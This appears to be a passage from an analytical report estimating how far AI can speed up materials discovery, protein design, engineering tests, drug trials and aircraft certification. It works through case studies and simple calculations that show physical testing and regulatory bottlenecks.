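The two groups still disagree about some of the X-ray patterns, partly because the A-Lab team counts a disordered version of a target as a success. But the correction removes the claim that mattered for the speed of discovery. A robot that can make a compound without being given its recipe could save chemists a great deal of routine work, though A-Lab has not been shown to find two new materials a day. The original figures still circulate, for example in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating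 Materials Discovery*, a February 2026 review.

At the A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need 311 years to try making all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. A hundred laboratories could do it in about three years, since the experiments don't depend on each other. Investors also seem to expect more laboratories to speed up the work. Periodic Labs, co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories.

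### Other robot laboratories

Robots do best when each experiment is short and produces a number that software can try to improve. One system in Germany can make and measure about 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University saved time by changing the experiment itself rather than by thinking faster. It measured a chemical reaction every half second while the ingredients flowed past, instead of waiting up to an hour for each mixture to finish, and collected at least ten times as much data as before.

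Also in 2025, a group at MIT reported on CRESt, which combines AI models with robots that make and test materials. In three months it explored more than 900 compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst it found for one type of fuel cell contained eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The researchers still did most of the debugging when experiments gave inconsistent results.

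Lila Sciences' catalyst project was similar. The company's chief executive told Brodsky that a new composition emerged roughly every two weeks, or about eight or nine over the project's four months.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The system tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40%. It needed three rounds of experiments over two months to beat the previous best result. People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines.

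These results support the claim that automation can substantially speed up the search for a better recipe. But a fuel-cell catalyst also has to keep working for thousands of hours, and a robot that tests 39 samples a day can't measure durability any faster.

### AlphaFold's 80 years

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that experiments would have taken 80 years and 300 billion research-hours to do what AlphaFold did in one year.

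Spread over 200 million proteins, 300 billion hours is 1,500 hours each, which is plausible for a difficult experiment. The 80 years are harder to reconstruct. Laboratories add about 15,000 measured structures a year to the public Protein Data Bank, and at that rate 200 million would take some 13,000 years. Finishing in 80 years would require the number added to grow by about 9% every year. The 300 billion hours are also unrealistic as a measure of the work AI saved, because they would occupy all of the world's roughly ten million researchers for 15 years, and nobody would have paid for that.

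Biologists generally measured the proteins they cared about most, so the later ones are worth less on average. Suppose the second most useful structure is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total value of N structures is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

Going from 200,000 structures to 200 million multiplies their number by 1,000 but their total value by only about 1.5. This estimate of value is too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers had tried and failed for decades to measure some very important proteins. Still, it shows that a calculation of years saved can overstate progress by a huge factor even when its count of structures is correct.

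MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that AlphaFold's predictions leave out details that experiments reveal, such as how other molecules attach to a protein, which matter for drugs. They expect its largest benefits to come later. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, reported in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Better-funded groups may have adopted it sooner, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole increase. Either way, 40% is a more realistic guide than a factor of 80 to how much faster structural biologists now work.

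### Designing new proteins

Design provides a more direct test, because a laboratory can make the protein and see whether it does its job. One common task is to design a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. If each design has an independent chance p of binding, the number of designs n needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

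At a success rate of 0.1%, a laboratory needs about 3,000 designs. At 11% it needs 26, and at 46% only five.

Older physics-based software usually succeeded with well under 1% of its protein designs. In 2023 the AI program RFdiffusion reached 19% across five targets, and in 2025 another program, BindCraft, averaged about 46%. The targets differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but testing that once required thousands of samples can now often be done on a single laboratory plate.

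General-purpose AI models can now do some of this work too. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. According to UA.News, which summarized a report in Nature, about 11% of the designs bound. Specialized programs helped supply the amino-acid sequences and select candidates, so the 11% doesn't measure what GPT-6.2 can do alone. It is also lower than the best specialized programs have achieved. The result matters mostly because engineers could apply a general model to problems for which nobody has built a specialized one.

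A protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine, which must also be safe, reach the right tissue and pass clinical trials. OpenAI warned in 2025, when describing a model it built with the start-up Retro Biosciences, that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value. Proteins redesigned by that model raised markers of stem-cell reprogramming more than 50-fold in cell cultures. This large effect on a laboratory measurement can't be converted into years of medical progress.

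Protein design is perhaps the clearest case of AI removing an obstacle that had lasted for decades. Drexler proposed in 1981 that designed proteins could lead to machines that build things with atomic precision, but reliable ways to design such proteins took 40 years to arrive. In AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that the path is now open but still requires several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck there too, with AI setting the pace. The record for crystals suggests that making and identifying the devices could slow progress just as much.

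### From proposal to product

The table follows several of these projects from proposal to sale.

| Project | Proposed | Made or confirmed | Shown to be useful | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 381,000 stable crystals | 736 by 2023, all independently | None through GNoME by April 2024 | None known |
| A-Lab | 57 targets | 36 | Not tested | None known |
| MatterGen | One crystal chosen for synthesis | One, from a known family | Slightly worse than a known relative | None known |
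| GPT-6.2 proteins | Designs for five targets | About 11% bound | Not yet known | None known |
| Lila catalysts | Not disclosed | A new composition every two weeks or so | Claimed by the company | Seeking partners |

The 736 compounds are 0.2% of the 381,000, but this is not a success rate, because hardly anyone has tried to make the rest. None of these projects is known to have sold what it made, and few have shown that what they made is useful. As The Stack reported, Cheetham and Seshadri objected that GNoME's compounds "cannot yet be regarded as materials", since nobody had demonstrated a function for them. In earlier work, they found that most breakthroughs, including lithium-ion batteries, came from finding new uses for compounds that chemists already knew. If so, AI might achieve more by looking for uses for known compounds than by proposing new ones.

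Suppose a laboratory can try K candidates a year. The number of products it eventually delivers each year is

K × share made × share of those useful × share of those sold

If AI already proposes more candidates than a laboratory can try to make, a longer list doesn't by itself lead to more products. A laboratory that makes 1,000 attempts a year, succeeds in 60% of them, finds 1% of the results useful and sells 10% of the useful ones delivers 0.6 products a year. If AI chooses better candidates and raises the useful share to 5%, the laboratory delivers three products a year. Robots can also increase the number of attempts, and the two gains multiply. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, doubt that data alone will improve the choice of materials much, because there is too little of it and synthesis is too complicated. They want AI models to draw on chemists'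 knowledge too.

The last steps usually take longest. In 2011, the US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated that a new material takes 10 to 20 years or more to get from discovery to market. A designed protein has reached the market faster. The COVID-19 vaccine SKYCovione carries pieces of the virus on a protein particle that researchers at the University of Washington designed with pre-AI software and published in 2016. South Korea approved the vaccine in June 2022, but by then most people had already had other vaccines, and its maker stopped production within months for lack of demand.

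One study appeared to measure the effect of AI on this whole sequence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, described a company that had given an AI tool to about a thousand materials scientists at different times. He reported that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. By then newspapers and economists had cited it widely, and Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* had used it to argue that AI-designed materials were "no pipe-dream". Nobody has published a comparable measurement from a company since.

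## How long physical testing takes and what can shorten it

Records from chip factories, aircraft test rigs and rocket launches show that much of the time spent building and testing a new product goes on queues, repairs and repeated tests, which money or better design could reduce. The rest is serial time, which ranges from minutes for a rocket firing to several years for reactor steel.

### Making something to test

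A finished chip typically arrives about six months after tape-out, according to TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025). The factory makes masks, which are templates for the layers of the circuit, and then builds the layers on silicon wafers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written when 7-nanometre chips were new, reports that a mask takes almost ten days to make and that a 7-nanometre chip then spends 80 to 85 days in the factory, or about a day per layer. Packaging and final tests can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. Together these steps take four to five months.

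Chip factories have also become slower. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), from the chip industry association SEMI, found that the average time a wafer spends in the factory had grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that would double it in five years. SEMI attributes this to more complex processes and stricter quality control.

Waiting is the largest part of a wafer's time in the factory, so most of that time is probably not serial. Wafers travel in lots of 25, and each lot queues for the next machine. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the time that a machine is busy. Machines busy 95% of the time therefore cause almost five times as much waiting as machines busy 80% of the time. Factories accept the longer queues because idle machines are expensive. A customer can pay extra to send its wafers to the front of each queue.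 If a normal lot takes two or three times as long as the processing alone, this could cut 80 days to between 27 and 40.

For many metal and plastic parts, the delay comes from making the tools. A steel mould for a plastic part commonly takes one to three months to make. To cast a turbine blade, a foundry machines a metal die, uses it to shape wax copies of the blade, and coats them with layers of ceramic that each need hours to dry. The first casting can easily take several months. For a prototype, a 3D printer can make the wax copy without a die, which saves much of that time, but the ceramic still has to dry.

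Machined parts don't need a mould, but Keil points out that making them isn't automatic either. A machinist has to choose the block of metal, the cutting tools, the order of the cuts and a way to hold the part in place. AI could plausibly take over that planning.

### Running the test

Boeing put the fourth 777-9 it built straight into a test rig, where hydraulics bend the wings and the cabin is pressurized to simulate complete flights. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) reports that the rig averages about 160 flights a day and has to complete 120,000, equivalent to more than three lifetimes of service. At that rate, the test takes 750 days without stops. By July 2026 the rig had passed 63,000 flights, leaving about another year of testing.

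Such tests already save a lot of time. According to Boeing (1997), the original 777 went through 120,000 simulated flights, equal to 60 years of service, in about 26 months, from January 1995 to March 1997. Each flight took four minutes instead of 90. The test could leave out most of the cruise because fatigue cracks in metal grow mainly with the number and size of the loads, not with the time between them. The rig was also faster than the 777-9's, at about 250 flights a day. Boeing doesn't explain why, but the 777-9's longer wings may take more time to bend and release.

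Fatigue testing usually doesn't delay an aircraft's entry into service. The original 777 began carrying passengers in June 1995, five months after its fatigue test started. The 787's test ran from 2010 to 2015, although FlightGlobal had reported a plan for three years, and airlines began flying the aircraft in 2011. Airlines can fly an aircraft during the test as long as the rig has simulated many more flights than any aircraft in the fleet has made. Boeing's *787 Quality Information* reports 165,000 simulated flights, about 32,000 a year, while an average 787 makes about 600 a year. A rig that ran twice as fast would therefore not bring a new airliner to market sooner, though designers of the next one would learn sooner where the structure cracks.

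The standard endurance test for a new jet engine lasts only 150 hours. A good airliner engine lasts 20,000 hours between overhauls, and running an engine that long on a test stand would take 2.3 years nonstop. Manufacturers shorten this by running test engines at high power for more of the time than airlines do, because many parts wear fastest at high power.

Testing how many charge cycles a battery can survive takes months. A cell that needs an hour to charge and an hour to discharge completes 12 cycles a day, so 1,000 cycles take 83 days and 4,000 take 11 months. Charging faster would shorten the test, but it also damages the cell in ways that gentle daily use does not.

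Reactor materials take the longest to test. Neutrons knock atoms out of place in the metal, and engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom. A steel part near the core of an ordinary power reactor may accumulate about 80 displacements per atom over 60 years. The fastest test reactors produce roughly 10 to 20 a year, so reaching 80 takes four to eight years. An ion beam can do as much damage in about a day, but only in the outermost few micrometres of the metal. The faster damage also gives atoms less time to move back or gather into clusters, so the steel may swell or harden differently than it would in a reactor.

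### Testing again after a failure

A failed test adds the time needed to find the cause, change the design and build another test article. Chip makers usually have to redesign and rebuild at least once. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. That 5% is only about 16 of 320 respondents, and the survey had particularly strong participation from teams designing processors and AI chips.

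Suppose a chip takes nine months to design and then needs three versions that take six months each. Designing it instantly would save nine months, while getting the first version right would save twelve. Some later versions take less than six months because a factory can hold back half-finished wafers and change only the wiring. Siemens found that checking designs takes about half of project time. AI that checks designs better could therefore shorten both the work before tape-out and the time spent on later versions.

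Repairing a large structure during a fatigue test can take longer than simulating a lifetime of use. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, a bulkhead in an F-35B fighter cracked after 1,055 of a planned 16,000 simulated flight hours. Analysing and repairing the crack took 16 months. Testing restarted in January 2012, and the rig simulated another 5,945 hours by the end of October. At that rate, it could have simulated a full 8,000-hour lifetime in about 13 months.

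Further repairs changed the test aircraft so much that it no longer represented production aircraft. By 2019 the programme had cancelled a planned third lifetime of testing and ordered a new test aircraft with a redesigned structure, according to DOT&E.

Lockheed Martin kept building F-35Bs during testing. The War Zone's *USMC's Older F-35Bs May Only Be Able To Fly Around A Quarter* reported that the earliest ones may reach only about a quarter of their intended 8,000 flight hours. Faster design would make such shortfalls more common if companies launched each generation before they had finished testing the last. The F-35's software had a similar problem when the programme moved to a new release every six months. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found that this left too little time for testing, and significant problems emerged only in the field.

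### Ageing products in an oven

Heat speeds up many of the chemical reactions that wear out electronics, plastics and batteries, so engineers age products in ovens. The Arrhenius formula gives the acceleration factor, AF, which is how many times faster the product ages in the oven than in use:

AF = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy, the energy barrier that atoms or molecules must cross for the damage to happen. Boltzmann's constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvins.

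A part with an activation energy of 0.7 eV that runs at 55 °C (328 K) in use ages about 78 times faster in an oven at 125 °C (398 K), so ten years of ageing takes about 47 days. The factor of 78 is exp(4.35), where 4.35 is the product of E/k, about 8,120, and the difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures in kelvin, about 0.000536.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy, as the table shows for the same two temperatures.

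| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Oven time for ten years of ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 163 days |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 47 days |
| 0.9 eV | 270 | 14 days |

If engineers assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV and the true value is 0.5 eV, their 47-day test covers less than three years of use. They can estimate the activation energy by ageing parts at several temperatures, but the coolest oven determines how long the test takes.

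The method fails when one mechanism causes failures in the oven and another causes them in use. Suppose one mechanism has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and would destroy the part after 20 years at 55 °C, while a second has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and would destroy it after five years. At 125 °C the first takes 94 days and the second takes 283, so every part in the oven fails from the first. The engineers multiply 94 days by 78 and predict a life of 20 years, but customers' parts fail after five.

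Some damage gets worse in the cold. When a lithium-ion battery charges quickly at low temperature, metallic lithium can build up on one electrode, and testing the battery in a hot oven would not reveal this.

NASA's Orion capsule lost pieces of its heat shield while returning from its first lunar flight in 2022. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they used much higher heating rates than the shield met in flight. According to NASA, the intense heat in those tests made the charred surface porous, so gas from inside the material could escape. During the actual return, milder heat formed char more slowly while the material still produced gas, so pressure built up and cracked pieces off. A crew would have been safe, but NASA needed 121 further tests to establish the cause, which it announced two years after the flight.

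### Replacing tests with simulations

A simulation can replace a test only after validation. Engineers predict a measurement, make it, and compare the difference with the uncertainty in both:

difference = S − D

uncertainty = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. The three uncertainties come from the computer's approximations, inputs such as material properties, and the instruments. Suppose a simulation predicts a stress of 300 megapascals in a wing and a gauge measures 330. If the three uncertainties are 10, 15 and 12, the combined uncertainty is about 22. The difference of 30 is larger, so the simulation is probably missing something. A smaller difference would support the simulation, but only for similar structures under similar loads.

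Boeing builds up this evidence in stages, from thousands of small material samples to parts, assemblies and finally a whole aircraft. It ran more than 100,000 smaller tests for the 787. American rules let manufacturers rely on structural analysis alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown it to be reliable. Euro NCAP, which rates the crash safety of cars, similarly accepts simulations of some side impacts once the carmaker has shown that they match physical tests.

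The 787 also shows that a simulation can miss a failure. In May 2009, engineers were bending the wings of a test aircraft when layers of carbon fibre separated where the wing meets the body. According to Aerospace Testing International, the layers separated just above the largest load expected in service, although the structure had to withstand 150% of that load. Boeing's models had not predicted the failure. The join was not passing the load through its titanium fasteners as designed, and stress built up where separate composite parts met.

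FlightGlobal reported at the time that the area was only "a few square inches" on each side. Boeing had planned the first flight for the end of June, but had to redesign and reinforce 34 points, and the 787 first flew on 15 December. *Dreamliners don't crack* (James, 2015) reports that the flaw also delayed the start of the fatigue test by 18 months. When that test ran, the composite structure showed no fatigue over 165,000 simulated flights, as Boeing's models had predicted, although the company's simulations had been wrong about one join.

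A good simulation can also take longer to complete than the real tests. The F-35's final trials included 64 simulated missions against modern defences. DOT&E warned that these could mislead decision-makers unless engineers first checked the simulator against real flights. Pilots completed almost all the real flights within about two years of starting in December 2018, but the simulated missions weren't finished until September 2023. An unvalidated simulator is therefore a bottleneck. AI could help engineers write the simulator faster, but it can't supply the flight data needed to validate it.

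### Learning more from each test

Building several prototypes at once saves time when a design might fail for many unrelated reasons. If each of four versions has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 94%. This approach is less useful for advanced chips. At the 5% success rate in Siemens' survey, a company would need 14 versions for an even chance that at least one works, and a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars. The versions would probably also share some faults, especially if the same AI designed them all.

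Testing many copies of one design also saves time if failures strike at random. To show with 95% confidence that a part fails at a rate below λ per hour, engineers need about

3/λ

hours of testing without a failure, added up over all copies. For a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours, that is 300,000 hours, which would take one part 34 years and 300 parts only 42 days. But this assumes that an old part is no more likely to fail than a new one. If a bearing wears out after 5,000 hours, all 300 copies could pass a 42-day test and fail in their first year of continuous use.

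More sensors rarely shorten a test, but they can shorten the search for the cause of a problem. Strain gauges on the 787's wing gave readings that differed from the model's predictions. Sensors buried at different depths in Orion's heat shield helped engineers recreate the flight conditions in a laboratory. Engineers can also add an experiment to a test they already planned to run. In 2026, SpaceX left one heat-shield tile off its Starship rocket to measure the loads on the neighbouring tiles (Spaceflight Now, 2026).

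Data from earlier products can replace some tests of a new one. Boeing has checked its method for predicting fatigue life against full-scale tests and service records of five aircraft families. Such data give it a large advantage over an AI company that has never built an aircraft, but they mostly help with designs similar to earlier ones. The 787's wing join, for example, failed where Boeing was using composites in a way it had little experience with.

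The strongest evidence for letting AI choose the tests comes from batteries. In 2020 a team from Stanford University, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute wanted to find which of 224 fast-charging schedules made battery cells last longest. One model predicted how long a cell would last from its first 100 or so cycles, so the team could stop each test early. Another chose which schedules to try next, favouring those with long predicted lives or uncertain predictions. The search took 16 days, whereas running every test to the end would have taken more than 500.

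The early predictions worked because the team had already run similar cells until they wore out. For a new kind of battery, somebody would have to run those slow tests first, so the time savings would begin with the second design. This suits incremental innovation but makes it harder to skip generations of technology.

### Starship and the Space Launch System

SpaceX builds Starship prototypes quickly, flies them knowing that some will fail, and uses the results to change the next ones. NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) followed a more conventional plan, with years of analysis and ground tests before a first flight that was expected to succeed. The table compares the two up to mid-November 2026, with SLS launch dates from Boeing's *Space Launch System*.

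| | Starship | SLS |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | 20 April 2023 | 16 November 2022 |
| Most recent flight | 13 November 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
| Flights | 15 | 2 |
| Failures | 5 | 0 |
| Average interval | 93 days | 1,232 days |

Starship's intervals between flights were 13 times shorter on average. Dinner's *SpaceX launches Starship on 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026) reports that the most recent was 46 days, from Flight 14 on 28 September to Flight 15, and that SpaceX called off a planned booster catch on Flight 15. Major redesigns take longer. SpaceX needed seven months to fly the third version of the rocket, according to *SpaceX Starship Flight 12 launch updates* (2026).

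The time to reach orbit differed much less. NASA began developing SLS in 2011, and it reached orbit on its first flight 11 years later. SpaceX flew its first small Starship test vehicle in 2019 and put a Starship into orbit in September 2026, about seven years later, or ten years after Elon Musk presented an early version of the design in 2016. SpaceX was therefore 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast, depending on the start date.

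That comparison is unfair to SpaceX in some ways. Several earlier Starships deliberately stopped just short of orbit, and making both stages reusable is a harder goal. SLS also started with engines and booster designs from the Space Shuttle. But it shows that flying 13 times as often doesn't necessarily mean progressing 13 times as fast.

A Starship flight lasts between a few minutes and about a day, so nearly all of the 93 days is spent building and modifying rockets, investigating failures and waiting for permission to fly. AI could help with much of this work, but ordinary shortages would still cause delays. Keil recalls that in 2006 SpaceX had to postpone an engine firing on a Pacific island because the nearest replacement for a small electrical part was about 6,000 miles away.

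NASA now also wants to shorten the interval between launches to ten months and to change less between missions, according to Design Development Today's *Amid Ongoing Delays, NASA Announces Big Structural Changes to Lunar Program*.

### Which products could develop ten times faster

A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps that can't be shortened take no more than a tenth of the present schedule. Small drones, antennas, brackets, hand tools and laboratory instruments could often meet that condition, because a workshop can make a prototype in days, a test takes hours, and a failure costs little. Small rocket engines may also meet it, unless they have to survive hundreds of firings. Some electronics use chips that the customer can reconfigure after buying them, so a new circuit for one of these needs no factory.

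Advanced chip projects could become several times faster. Suppose a project takes 18 months to reach tape-out and then needs three versions at six months each, for a total of three years. If AI cut the design work to a few weeks, the first version worked and the company paid to skip the queues, the project might take four months, a ninth of the time. If it still needed three versions, it would be only about three times faster.

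Airliner development could not speed up enough under present methods to fit centuries of progress into a few years. The 787's flight tests took 20 months of a programme that lasted about seven years, so the programme would have been only about four times faster even if every other step had taken no time. More test aircraft would shorten flight testing somewhat, but they would have to be built first. For car batteries, AI can speed up the search for a better charging schedule far more than it can speed up the tests needed to show that a new chemistry will last 15 years.

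Materials for nuclear reactors are furthest from a tenfold speed-up. If irradiation alone takes four to eight years, a tenfold reduction would be possible only if the present programme lasted at least 40 years. Engineers can't yet fully test wall materials for fusion power plants, because no existing machine produces enough fusion neutrons to cause a lifetime's damage.

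## How long regulatory approval takes and what sets the time

Regulators approve medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors only after the maker has shown that they are safe, and producing that evidence usually takes much longer than reviewing it. For a new medicine, trials take about nine years on average and review takes a little over one. Makers are also delayed by preparing documents and waiting for permission to take the next step, especially with aircraft.

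### Trials of new medicines

A new medicine normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I checks its safety, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II gives it to up to a few hundred patients to find the right dose and look for signs that it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

| Stage | Average length | Share that move on |
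|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Official review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The stages add up to 10.5 years, and multiplying the shares gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering phase I reaches the market. The trial phases include recruiting patients, writing reports and planning the next trial as well as treating people.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review a standard application in ten months and an urgent one in six, after a 60-day initial check for wholly new drugs. In 2025, it introduced vouchers that promise some companies a decision within one or two months. For an average drug, a decision that fast would shorten the total time to approval from 10.5 years to about 9.3, a speedup of only 1.1 times.

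### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI helped find both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. One AI program searched gene data and scientific papers for a protein to block and picked TNIK. Another proposed molecules that might block it, and chemists made and tested fewer than 80.

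The phase IIa trial in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and 83% of patients on the highest single dose had at least one side effect, compared with 71% on the placebo. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out in one breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest single dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo.

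This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlap, and if the drug did nothing, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time. The actual chance is higher because this was the best of the three schedules the researchers tried.

*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) announced the start of phase III in July 2026, and the first patient received a dose that September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The last two rows of the table assume that rentosertib will go from phase III to approval as fast as nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease. Nerandomilast's main trial began in September 2022, and the FDA approved the drug in October 2025.

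| Step | Date | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | Mid-2019 | |
| Phase I begins | February 2022 | 2.5 |
| Phase IIa begins | Mid-2023 | 1.4 |
| Phase IIa result | November 2024 | 1.4 |
| First phase III patient | September 2026 | 1.8 |
| Phase III result (assumed) | September 2028 | 2.0 |
| Approval (assumed) | October 2029 | 1.1 |

AI seems to have saved the most time at the start of drug development. Companies often need four to six years to get from a target to a first trial, and Insilico took two and a half. But the whole process would still take about ten years, even if nothing else goes wrong.

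Insilico took 22 months to get from the phase IIa result to the first phase III patient, nearly as long as the whole discovery stage. In that time it had to plan the larger trial, agree on its design with regulators and raise the money. It also listed its shares in Hong Kong at the end of 2025. Better software could have shortened the planning, but probably not the fundraising.

The next table shows how much sooner rentosertib would reach patients if more and more of these steps took no time but regulators still required the same evidence.

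| Steps that take no time | Years left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 1 |
| Documents and review after phase III | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the gap before phase III | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Also discovery | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Also recruiting patients and other delays within trials | About 1.5 | 7 |

If documents and review took no time, the process would be only 1.1 times faster, or 1.4 times faster if paperwork explained the whole gap before phase III. The last row of the table is closer to the serial time. Each patient took the drug for 12 weeks in phase IIa, phase III trials for this disease typically treat each patient for 52 weeks, and phase I adds a few more weeks. Most of the other three years in trials went, or will go, to finding patients and handling data. More hospitals and money could shorten that, but even the speed-up in the last row is less than tenfold.

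### Whether AI-found drugs fail less often

A drug that fails in phase II has often taken five years or more, so choosing better candidates could save more time than speeding up paperwork. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of drugs that AI had helped discover. In phase I, 21 of 24 (88%) had succeeded, compared with the usual 52%. In phase II, 4 of 10 (40%) had succeeded, compared with the usual 29%.

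The phase I result is unlikely to be luck, though it may not be due to AI. Some of these drugs act on proteins that earlier drugs had shown to be safe to target. Companies also drop many ordinary drugs after phase I for business reasons, which lowers the usual success rate. The phase II sample is too small to support much of a conclusion, because ten ordinary drugs would produce at least four successes about a third of the time.

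If both rates held up and later stages stayed as they are, about 18% of AI-found drugs entering phase I would reach the market instead of 8%. The same number of trials would produce more than twice as many medicines, but each would still take as long. However, companies usually learn in phase II whether blocking a target helps patients, and designing better molecules with AI doesn't help if the target is wrong. BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed in phase II in 2023.

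In December 2025, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that scientists designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, had succeeded in phase III trials. Its target was already well known, so the success is stronger evidence of AI's ability to design molecules than of its ability to choose targets.

### The Boeing 777X

Aircraft makers produce much of their evidence before the regulator will count any of it. Where existing rules don't fit a new feature, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first writes special conditions, as it did for the 777X's folding wingtips. The FAA must then grant a type inspection authorization (TIA) before its staff can join test flights and the results can count towards certification. Boeing needs five TIAs for the 777X.

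| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Boeing launches the 777X and plans to deliver it in 2020 |
| January 2020 | First flight |
| May 2021 | The FAA refuses to start certification flights |
| July 2024 | The FAA authorizes the first phase |
| November 2025 | The FAA authorizes the third phase |
| June 2026 | The FAA authorizes phase 4B |
| October 2026 | Boeing is still waiting for permission to complete the flight tests |

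The original 777 took 10 months to go from first flight to certification, the 737 MAX took 13 and the 787 took 20, according to *Citing a Serious Flight Test Incident and Lack of Design Maturity*, a 2021 Seattle Times report published on AviationPros. The 777X has already taken almost seven years, including four and a half before certification flights could begin.

A shortage of flight time caused little of that delay. By July 2026, the test fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours, according to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). That averages about 15 hours a month for each of the four aircraft, which an airline might fly with one aircraft in a day or so. Boeing had still completed only half of the planned certification testing.

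The FAA refused in 2021 because, its local manager wrote, "the aircraft is not yet ready." In a test flight in December 2020, the aircraft's nose had pitched sharply without any command from the pilots, and the agency had not yet seen Boeing fully carry out its fixes. The software for the central computing system was unfinished, and the agency had no preliminary safety assessment to review. It also found that the computer supplier had reused data from the 787 incorrectly.

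Much of this was software and analysis, which AI could plausibly speed up, so AI might help more with certification than the length of the physical tests suggests. If the 777X had been certified 20 months after its first flight, as the 787 was, Boeing would have had its certificate in September 2021, less than eight years after launch. The FAA's administrator expects certification in early 2027, more than 13 years after launch (Air Data News, 2026). Matching the 787's 20 months would therefore have made the whole programme about 1.7 times faster.

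Some of the delay since then has come from the approval process. In October 2025, Boeing moved the first delivery to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge (Boeing, 2025). Chief executive Kelly Ortberg blamed certification, not any newly discovered technical problem (FOX 13 Seattle, *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays*, 2025). According to Aerospace America, the FAA was still working with Boeing on the analysis needed to authorize the next phase. Within about two weeks, Boeing had permission for the third of the five phases (Reuters, *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials*, 2025). Phase 4B, which covers avionics, stability and human factors, followed seven months later (AIN, 2026).

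Then a physical problem added to the delay. Tests showed that a seal in the middle of the new GE9X engine wore out sooner than GE Aerospace had expected. The company disclosed the problem in February 2026, had found the cause by April and was shipping engines with a redesigned seal by the third quarter, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* (2026). Boeing can use the old seal for its certification tests, but the new one needs its own approval, which GE expected to take a few more months.

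In September, Boeing warned that some tests could slip into 2027 because it was waiting for engine approvals (*Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X*, 2026). On 27 October, Ortberg said that the FAA had still not given permission to complete the flight tests (东方财富网, *波音首席执行官表示：仍未获得美国联邦航空管理局（FAA）授权完成777X飞行测试认证*, 2026). Boeing still kept its plan to deliver the first aircraft in 2027 (Airways, *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash*, 2026).

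The seal also shows that approval can delay incremental improvements. The FAA had certified the engine in 2020, yet one improved part needed a new round of tests and paperwork. If a design system found an improvement every week, each one would need approval, so the manufacturer would probably save up the changes and certify many of them together. Customers would then get the improvements later.

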